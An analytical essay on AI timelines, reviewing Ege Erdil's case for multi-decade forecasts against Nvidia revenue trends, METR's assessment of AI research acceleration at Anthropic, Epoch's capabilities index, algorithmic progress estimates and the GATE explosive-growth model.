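Ho's forecast is fairly typical of people who work on AI. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published in Epoch's newsletter that April, argued for a much longer wait. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and around a 30% chance that it would happen within 10 years. He noted that many of his colleagues expected it much sooner.

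The essay's forecast is clearly more cautious than that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thought at the time that AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years. But the economist William Nordhaus thought the wait might still be more than a century, and Erdil expected most people to find his own 20-year estimate aggressive.

His case has three parts. At its current growth rate, the AI industry's revenue would reach the level implied by full automation in about eight years, but growth that fast usually slows. AI is unlikely to set off a runaway improvement in its own software that would make up for the slowdown. And AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces, and building that much will take a long time.

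### How Erdil arrived at $20 trillion

People who expect AI to do all remote work soon usually point to how much it has improved in the past five years. Erdil objected that this doesn't settle which trend to extend. No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, and extending the trend in labour's share of the US economy gives an estimate of a century or more. He chose Nvidia's revenue, which the company publishes every quarter and which includes sales of chips to large technology companies as well as AI labs.

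He then estimated how large that revenue would be if AI did all remote work. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. With US output at about $27 trillion, this gives:

0.60 × 0.46 × $27 trillion ≈ $7.4 trillion a year

The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying the US figure by four gives a world total of roughly $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because jobs of this kind account for a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

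The $20 trillion threshold is probably too high. It is based on what employers now pay people, while Nvidia's revenue is what companies pay for chips. If AI does a job for a tenth of the wage, companies could automate it completely and spend far less on chips than they did on salaries. Nvidia also receives only part of what customers spend on AI. But companies will buy chips for robots and for tasks that nobody is paid to do today, so Nvidia's revenue could reach the threshold before AI can do every remote job.

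### The extrapolation with Nvidia's latest results

In April 2025, Nvidia's annualised revenue would have taken seven to eight years to reach $20 trillion at a constant percentage growth rate. Erdil considered this unrealistic. Growth had been linear since early 2023, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. He thought that was far too pessimistic and settled on an estimate in between.

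Nvidia's growth has since sped up, ending the linear trend that Erdil described. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Annualised revenue rose from $228 billion to $463 billion over that year, an average increase of nearly $60 billion a quarter. In the most recent quarter alone, it rose by $78 billion.

Revenue must grow 43-fold, or 5.43 doublings, to get from $463 billion to $20 trillion. If it keeps doubling every year, it will reach that level in about five and a half years, in early 2032.

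Erdil's main evidence that such growth slows was the internet. By his figures, the combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dotcom crash the growth rate fell by a factor of ten, and in real terms revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000. He assumed that AI's growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling. If the next doubling takes one year, the one after it takes 1/0.7, or 1.43 years, then 2.04, and so on. In total, 5.43 doublings would take 14 years. If growth declines smoothly instead of in steps, the time in years for n doublings is:

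T = (0.7⁻ⁿ − 1) / ln(1/0.7)

With n = 5.43, this gives almost 17 years. The same calculation with other rates of slowdown gives very different dates:

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 2032 |
| 10% | 7 | 2033 to 2034 |
| 20% | 10 to 11 | 2036 to 2037 |
| 30% (Erdil) | 14 to 17 | 2040 to 2043 |
| 40% | 23 to 29 | 2050 to 2056 |
| 50% (linear growth) | 45 to 61 | 2071 to 2087 |

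Erdil wrote, incorrectly, that the exact figure of 30% didn't matter because any slowdown at all would lead to multi-decade timelines. A 10% slowdown adds less than two years to the forecast. Even in 2025, when Nvidia was about seven doublings short of the threshold, a 10% slowdown would have given around 10 years. A 30% slowdown from that starting point would have given 26 to 31 years, which is longer than Erdil's median, so he can't have taken the 20 years from this calculation alone.

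Whether the wait is one decade or several therefore depends on the size of the slowdown, and Erdil gave little reason for choosing 30%. Nvidia's growth did not slow over its last doubling, and was 20% in the latest quarter, equivalent to 2.1-fold a year. Revenue growth at the leading AI companies has accelerated, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in the part of 2026 covered by Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Todd leaves out Google's Gemini and attributes the acceleration to Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year and makes up an increasing share of the total.

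Nvidia's forecasts support Erdil better. The company expects revenue to grow about 75% in its 2028 fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Slowing from 103% growth to 75% would reduce doublings per year from 1.02 to 0.81, or by about a fifth. Nvidia also forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, but that quarter has an extra week, as secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes. Over the usual 13 weeks, revenue would be about $121 billion, only 4% more than in the previous quarter. The real slowdown may be smaller, because companies tend to set forecasts they can beat and this one assumes no sales of data-centre computing chips to China.

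Nvidia's revenue also can't keep doubling indefinitely. At $20 trillion, it would equal nearly a fifth of what the world now produces in a year. That seems unlikely by 2032 unless AI has already made the economy much larger. Some slowdown is therefore likely, but a rate of 20% is about as easy to defend as Erdil's 30%, and it brings the date forward by about five years.

### Could AI speed up its own development?

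Revenue trends would be a poor guide if AI suddenly began improving much faster. Many short timelines depend on a software-only singularity, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without matching growth in computing hardware. In this scenario, AI becomes better than people at programming and AI research well before it can do most other jobs. It then writes better AI software, so the same chips can run more and smarter automated researchers, which improve the software even faster.

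Erdil gave three reasons to doubt this. A researcher's job involves much more than writing code and reasoning about results, so it may be about as hard to automate as other remote work. Researchers also need chips and data to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would mostly be waiting for experiments to finish. Finally, many of the most important software improvements seem to work only at large scale, so companies might stop finding them without more computing power. Tom Davidson thinks this last effect is probably small.

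Erdil admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave a 10% chance of a software-only singularity within a decade, meaning that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. If all his objections failed, he thought this would be about as likely as not. The 10% implies he was about 80% confident that at least one objection held.

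### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

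METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities scale, the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%.

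This contradicts Erdil's prediction that algorithmic progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. By October 2026 AI had automated only a small part of the economy and could not do the whole job of an AI researcher. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This is consistent with Epoch's test, in which the best model achieved only 15% of a human method's gain. Erdil was apparently right that the job is hard to automate in full, but wrong to infer that research would not speed up much before that happened.

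A doubling is still far from the tenfold acceleration in Erdil's definition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after METR's report, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working, which helps show how far. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on training compute and software quality. Suppose compute contributes c to the yearly rate of progress and software contributes s. If that rate doubles while c stays the same, software must contribute 2(c + s) − c, or c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times as much as before. If software used to contribute between one and two times as much as compute, it is then improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

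Better software requires chips for experiments as well as researchers' work. If work and chips matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of each. To make it 2 to 3 times as fast without more chips, researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done. Cotra raised this to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

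Cotra thinks the acceleration could be self-reinforcing, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But in her model, a shortage of chips would strongly hold AI back. With no extra chips, researchers would have to get 100 times as much done for software to improve ten times as fast. And because ideas keep getting harder to find, AI must help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice the old pace.

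Chips may also explain some of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has good reason to buy more chips. METR considered training compute, which is different from the computing power used in experiments. When Tadepalli accounts for growth in experimental computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This supports Erdil's view that computing power has to grow along with research effort.

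Outsiders can't settle the argument, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on Erdil's objection about chips and data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself.)

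The published figures have other weaknesses. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes their progress harder to measure. The results cover well-specified tasks, while Erdil's forecast is mostly about tasks that are not well specified.

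Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to make its progress look fast, but its own statements seem to have understated that progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July, which Anthropic had not concluded at the time.

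Many people with short timelines treated the assessment as confirmation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, reads it as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. By his account, even the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who takes the possibility seriously, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. On the public evidence, Erdil's 10% now looks too low, mainly because AI has sped up research earlier than he expected. How much too low depends on whether chips will limit the next stage. The information that would help most in judging this is confidential.

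### Moravec's paradox and the computing power of brains

Finally, Erdil argues that AI workers won't be cheap or fast at first. He bases this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to make animals good at seeing, moving and coping with surprises, but almost no time to make humans good at algebra. Computers can therefore easily beat people at algebra, while tasks like assembling furniture remain difficult for them.

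Erdil thinks AI's advantage will shrink as it moves to tasks that evolution prepared people for. He estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online and writing a report.

He therefore assumed that to do all remote work, AI would need at least as much computing power as the people who do it now. A common estimate for one human brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives about 8 × 10²⁴ for 8 billion brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, the equivalent of 4 million people. Erdil projected that, if prices kept falling as they had, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years, more than ten times the total for all human brains.

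This comparison sets too high a threshold for the question he was asking, because only some of the world's 8 billion people do remote work. If one in ten do, their brains together perform 8 × 10²³ operations a second, less than a hundredth of the computing power Erdil expected in 20 years. He left such a wide margin partly because nobody knows how efficiently AI will use its computing power compared with a brain.

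The supply of chips has also grown quickly. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the same as Erdil's estimate for a human brain. In January 2026 Epoch estimated the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would match the computing power of all 8 billion human brains around the end of 2032. But the computing power that a dollar buys grows only about 1.35-fold a year, so spending on chips would have to rise by 85% a year until then. The date again depends on how soon spending slows, so this argument adds less independent support to the revenue forecast than it seems.

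Erdil offered more evidence that AI workers were not especially productive. In early 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for every H100 equivalent, close to the world's average output per person. That figure had not grown since ChatGPT came out, and he thought it might fall by 2030. Revenue per H100 equivalent has probably risen since then. Revenue at the leading companies grew 4.7-fold in 2025, while the world's computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year. The comparison is rough, because those companies may have been using a larger share of the chips.

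### The debate with Matthew Barnett

Erdil also defended his views in a recorded conversation with Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch. (Both have since left to found the company Mechanize.) Erdil and Barnett described themselves as close to the two poles of opinion within the organisation. Even so, Barnett said he was more conservative than Amodei. They gave these median forecasts:

| Milestone | Erdil | Barnett |
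|---|---|---|
| Economic growth above 5% a year for a couple of years | About 35 years | 10 to 15 years |
| AI that can do any job possible to do remotely | About 30 years | Not given |
| AI capable enough for growth of 30% a year | Not given | 10 to 15 years, or less |
| Actual growth of 30% a year | Not given | About 20 years or slightly more |

Erdil's estimate of 30 years for remote work is ten years longer than the median in his essay, though both date from around the same time. The gap suggests that neither number is precise.

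The two agreed that AI's main economic effect would come from doing ordinary work across the economy, and that brilliant AI scientists would matter less. They also agreed that the chance of a transformation was highest in the next ten years, because companies could not keep increasing computing power so quickly after that. They disagreed mainly about how impressive recent progress was.

Barnett argued that AI had been mastering one broad field after another: games in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and then mathematics and reasoning. He reasoned that if only three or four fields were left, AI might master them in 10 to 15 years. He was also struck by how quickly models mastered new benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models had gone from doing little better than guessing to beating experts in about a year.

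Erdil replied that AI succeeded in those earlier fields while training compute grew by a factor of about a billion, an increase that companies could not repeat. Barnett called this "a very good point". Erdil also doubted that anyone could count the remaining fields, because people notice some abilities only when AI turns out to lack them.

The missing ability that worried him most was agency, meaning the ability to carry out plans sensibly and adapt them when things change. He described a test in which one of ten files contains a password worth $3, and opening a file costs $1. Finding the password takes more than five attempts on average, so the best choice is to open none. Models usually started opening files anyway, even though they could solve much harder mathematical problems.

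He used chess to explain why such ordinary abilities might be the hardest to automate. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power, as well as better software, to improve from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ in size by far less than that, so evolution cannot have done much to make people good at chess. Nearly everyone can hold a fork or stick to a plan, which suggests that evolution shaped those skills far more.

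Barnett questioned Erdil's record, arguing that someone who keeps shortening a forecast every time he learns something new should shorten it a lot at once. Before he studied AI, Erdil might have said that growth of 30% a year was 200 years away. His estimate for remote work had fallen from 40 years to 30 since November 2023. Erdil answered that he had not changed his mind often enough to show a bias.

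He acknowledged that some of his forecasts had been wrong. He had thought AI would take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also predicted that leading AI companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in ten years' time, and now expected that by 2028 or 2029. He had "expected revenue growth to slow down" as the companies got bigger, but it had hardly slowed. The essay's long timeline depends on the same assumption, which had already been wrong once.

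Erdil said that a clear and rapid trend on a trustworthy test of agency would change his mind, and suggested testing models on video games they had never read a guide to. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects, is fairly close to what he wanted. Its best score has risen sixfold, which is fast progress, but AI still fails more than four projects in five.

### Slow at first, explosive later

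Erdil expects AI's effects to grow. He thinks that once AI has automated much of the economy, it could start a broader feedback loop. AI and robots would produce more goods, people would invest the proceeds in more chips and factories, and those would produce still more AI. Unlike a software-only singularity, this loop would increase computing power and data along with research effort, so a shortage of computing power or data would be less likely to stop it. He considers such explosive growth quite plausible. His disagreement with people who expect a sudden transformation is mostly about whether AI has to automate much of the economy first.

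Other people at Epoch have leaned towards earlier dates. Barnett said in the conversation that Anson Ho's timelines were close to his own, and Ho later predicted that AI would be able to do his job by the end of the decade. The essay therefore represents the cautious end of opinion at Epoch in 2025. According to the essay, simply extending the revenue trend leads to full automation of remote work in about eight years. More than a year and a half later, the trend still points to roughly the same date.

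## Findings that AI progress is fast or speeding up

In December 2025, eight months after Erdil's essay, Epoch reported that the best AI models had been improving almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. A single benchmark can rarely show such a change, because models often go from failing one to nearly mastering it within a year or two. So Epoch used its capabilities index, the ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of ability.

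### How the index puts models and tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers are co-authors. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Together they predict the model's score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. On a test with a steep slope, a small gain in capability raises a model's score from low to high. A shallow slope fits a test that mixes easy and hard questions.

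Suppose two models have taken two tests, but one result is missing:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 27% |
| Model B | Not tested | 73% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0 and both slopes at 1, Model A's 73% on the easy test means its capability is 1. Its 27% on the hard test means that test's difficulty is 2. Model B did as well on the hard test as A did on the easy one, so its capability is 3. B never took the easy test, but the formula predicts a score of 95%.

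The result depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same three scores would give it a difficulty of 1.5 and model B a capability of 2, half as far above A. Testing B on the easy test would show which slope is right, because B should score 95% with the original slope and 88% with a slope of 2. The method therefore needs many models that have been scored on several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and used a computer to search for the values that best reproduced those scores.

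The formula doesn't include dates or training compute, so any trend over time must come from the scores. The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150. One unit in the example above is about 24 ECI points, so the two-unit gap between A and B is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the best models of November 2026.

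When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. At that rate, the time horizon would triple each year if the index rose 8 points a year, and grow eightfold if it rose 15.

A single number also hides differences in what models do well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves identifying where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained about 71% of the variation in scores on average. That is enough to compare generations of models, but not to rank two models with similar scores.

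A more serious problem is that index points may not be equal units of ability. Epoch advises readers to ignore the absolute size of a trend and look only at whether it becomes steeper. But a steeper trend shows faster progress only if a point means the same at 120 as at 150. In one sense it does, since on any given test each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. However, different tests separate the models at each end of the scale, because older models score close to zero on the hardest tests and newer ones get nearly everything right on the easiest. So 10 points may not take as much research, or add as much practical value, at the top as at the bottom.

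### The acceleration of April 2024

For the December 2025 finding, Epoch AI took 149 models released over the previous four years and picked out the 17 that had set a record. It fitted two straight lines to those records, and the fit was best when the lines met on April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. According to Epoch AI, one of the two analysts was Yafah Edelman, who had argued a few months earlier that growth in computing power would slow.

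The scores behind the two lines suggest a less tidy history:

| Period | Best score at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (GLaM) to March 2023 (GPT-4) | 109 to 126 | 13 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 126 to 127 | 1 |
| April 2024 to November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 127 to 154 | 17 |

The slow first period in Epoch's analysis consisted of a fast stretch followed by a year in which nobody improved much on GPT-4. Part of the acceleration may therefore be a return to the earlier pace. The data can't settle this, because few benchmarks cover the oldest models. The 90% interval for the score of GLaM, a Google model, runs from 89 to 116, and Epoch warned against relying on scores from before 2023.

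The method can also report accelerations that didn't happen, so the December result was weak evidence by itself, though a good reason to look more closely. Ho and colleagues had tested a similar procedure on artificial data in which progress never sped up, and it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. When they ran it on real scores, they also found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold.

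### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. The simplest was a single straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, and repeated the test with later dates.

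| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Mostly software tasks, by length | Yes |
| Mathematics index | FrontierMath and other mathematics tests | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

On the three measures that sped up, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study supports the claim that progress sped up but provides little evidence about whether it will keep speeding up.

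The three measures are not fully independent. Both the ECI and the mathematics index use FrontierMath and two other mathematics tests. The higher token limit on FrontierMath had helped newer models, and Epoch had not yet corrected the faulty problems. METR's time horizon comes from separate data, but it mostly measures programming. Reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, so all three measures could have sped up even if progress in fields such as legal work had not.

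Some of the acceleration may also come from reasoning models using far more computing power per question, which the index doesn't measure. WeirdML, which limits what a model can do in each test, showed no acceleration. That fits this explanation, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to detect a change.

### Was the arrival of reasoning models a one-time step?

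Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, reports that the index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. If reasoning models had brought only a single jump, the index should soon have returned to its old pace, but it has not.

Four days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, according to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI gives o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of December 2024, a score of about 143. A rise of 14 points a year from there would reach 169 in November 2026, so the new record was about four months ahead of the trend. The comparison is approximate because Epoch changed the index's statistical method on November 4, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. The record has passed from one company to another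 12 times since GPT-4, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data.

The faster pace could still be temporary. In its notes on training compute, Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about a tenth as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as on its pretraining. Three months later, xAI implied in its launch presentation for Grok 4 that the two amounts were equal. A company can increase a small part of its training compute tenfold without needing many more chips. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total. By this argument, the pace should have begun to fall in 2026, but the index shows no sign of that so far. Better algorithms may have compensated for slower growth in reinforcement learning compute.

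### How fast do algorithms improve?

Epoch measures algorithmic progress by how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. If it falls threefold a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted the words in two standard collections of text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold reduction a year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). But they found that larger training runs had contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms had.

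The 2025 paper behind the ECI gives about sixfold a year. It assumes that:

C = k ln F + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The constant k is the amount that capability rises when developers use more compute without changing anything else. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the leading models. If b rises by that much, developers can reach the same capability with less compute by a factor of:

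e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. There were enough data for only three families of four models each:

| Family | k | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold |

Including the uncertainty in each estimate, the range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The researchers distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the result would be 4-fold or 5-fold, which is within the 2024 study's interval.

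The two estimates also measure different things. The first covers how efficiently a model learns to predict text, while the second covers benchmark scores, which also improve when developers teach a trained model to follow instructions or to reason. The second estimate also includes more recent models, so the difference could mean that progress has sped up. But it is poor evidence for that because the intervals are so wide.

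Outside estimates disagree even more. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate around ten times Epoch's. One participant in the discussion thought it plausible that the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls 16-fold to 26-fold a year, but thought those figures overstated algorithmic progress.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) challenges the idea that algorithms improve at a steady yearly rate. In its experiments, most of the gains came from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the discovery of how to balance model size against data. At the scale of 2023 training runs, replacing an older design with the transformer accounted for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. The benefit also grew with the size of the run. The paper compares an estimated 22,000-fold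 gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for very small models. If this is right, past averages are a poor guide to the next few years, which might bring another change as large as the transformer or only small refinements. Epoch's formula assumes the same rate at every scale, which Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test.

### The price of a given score

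Customers benefit from better algorithms mainly through lower prices. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch reported in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that could answer 75% of the questions on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same performance cost 0.04 cents a question.

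That example is a 750-fold fall, much faster than the average, so the rate depends heavily on the test and the score. An Epoch researcher gave a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in an earlier talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses some of Epoch's data, puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold.

Prices fall for several reasons besides better algorithms. Chips improve, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. Companies also accept lower profit margins when competitors catch up. And a small, cheap model can match an older one on a popular test without matching it on other work. So a 13-fold fall in price does not mean AI research has become 13 times as productive.

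Falling prices also show how soon an ability becomes cheap after a model first achieves it, but they provide little evidence of how quickly the best models improve. Companies can use the savings to run models for longer, so the best available answer can cost more even when matching last year's best answer costs far less.

### What Epoch expected by 2030

In September 2025 Epoch AI published *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned. It extended existing trends to the end of the decade, looked for reasons they might break, and found none that seemed compelling. It projected that the largest models in 2030 would use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, or about fourfold growth each year. The clusters to train them would cost about $200 billion each.

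The researchers expected better models because they thought compute drives progress. Once models start to improve on a test as developers add compute, they usually keep improving, so the researchers extrapolated from past scores. They concluded that by 2030 AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn sketches of proofs into a form that computers can check, and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. They expected much less change in physical work. New drugs take so long to test that any approved by 2030 would have to be in development already.

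The report deliberately does not forecast when AI will match skilled people at every intellectual task, on the grounds that nobody can extrapolate progress on a task where models have shown none. Its example was proving a substantial new theorem without help. Within a year, some mathematicians were crediting AI with substantial contributions to their research, so the example was soon out of date. Extrapolation gives a minimum estimate of progress and misses sudden advances.

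Not all the trends have held. The report predicted that AI companies' revenue would keep tripling every year, but it has grown faster. The world's stock of AI chips has grown at about the predicted rate. The largest known training runs have fallen behind the trend, but models still improved. The report allowed for this, stating that capabilities could improve faster than predicted "if compute is not a bottleneck".

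### GATE and explosive growth

Epoch's most dramatic results concern the economy. Economists who study AI sometimes discuss "explosive growth", in which world output grows by more than 30% a year instead of the usual 3%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews the arguments about it. The central one is that a country can use its savings to build more factories but not to create more workers. If AI could do people's jobs, companies could buy labour as they buy machines, which would start the feedback loop that Erdil considers plausible.

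In March 2025 Epoch turned this argument into a computer model called GATE, for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement, describes its three parts, which work in a loop:

1. The world invests in chips and in research on better hardware and software. The number of chips, their speed and the efficiency of the software together determine how much useful computing AI can do.
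2. More computing lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, starting with the easiest.
3. AI workers, people and machinery produce goods, and the world reinvests part of the proceeds.

An imaginary planner who knows the future decides how much to invest each year to make people as well off as possible over time.

A common objection to explosive growth is that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back everything else. If AI designs a million houses a day but people still have to build them, the number of houses barely changes. GATE allows for this with a parameter, ρ. Suppose AI makes labour unlimited in a share f of all tasks, while people in the other tasks carry on as before. The economy's total effective labour is then multiplied by:

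(1 − f)^(1/ρ)

The default in the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), is ρ = −0.65, which gives these results:

| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 |
| 70% | 6.4 |
| 90% | 35 |

Unlimited AI labour in 30% of tasks adds only about 70% to total output, so the remaining tasks do limit growth in output. But if this change took three years and investment in machinery kept pace, output would grow by about 20% a year. If it took thirty years, it would add less than 2% a year. High growth in GATE therefore depends largely on how quickly automation happens.

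Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the full model's default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when it has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. The forecast for 2027 is 23% growth, which they consider "extremely unlikely". They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that investors are unsure how much AI can automate, companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and people who lose their jobs never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, about as high as the fastest-growing East Asian economies reached in the 20th century.

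GATE's investment figures are much harder to believe. Its planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. Actual spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little, while accepting that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. They don't treat GATE's forecast of 23% growth as evidence in the same way, although it depends on the same spending. It would be more consistent to count both as signs that the default version of GATE doesn't describe the economy.

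Several assumptions push GATE's results upwards. It leaves out shortages of data and electricity, and it assumes that every task can be automated with enough computing. It treats software as a perfect substitute for people even in physical work, where AI would need robots. Other simplifications push the results downwards, since the model has no software-only singularity and technology outside AI never improves. Potlogea and Ho find it reassuring that critics attack GATE from both sides, but errors in opposite directions need not cancel out.

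Many of the default values are also guesses. The paper gives the maximum possible improvement in software as 10,000-fold in one place and 100,000-fold in another, with a possible range of 50-fold to 100 million-fold. Some of the framework and several values draw on reports that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson wrote at Open Philanthropy. A funder's ideas can enter research this way without anybody asking for a particular result. However, the paper cites the reports, and anyone can change the values in the online version.

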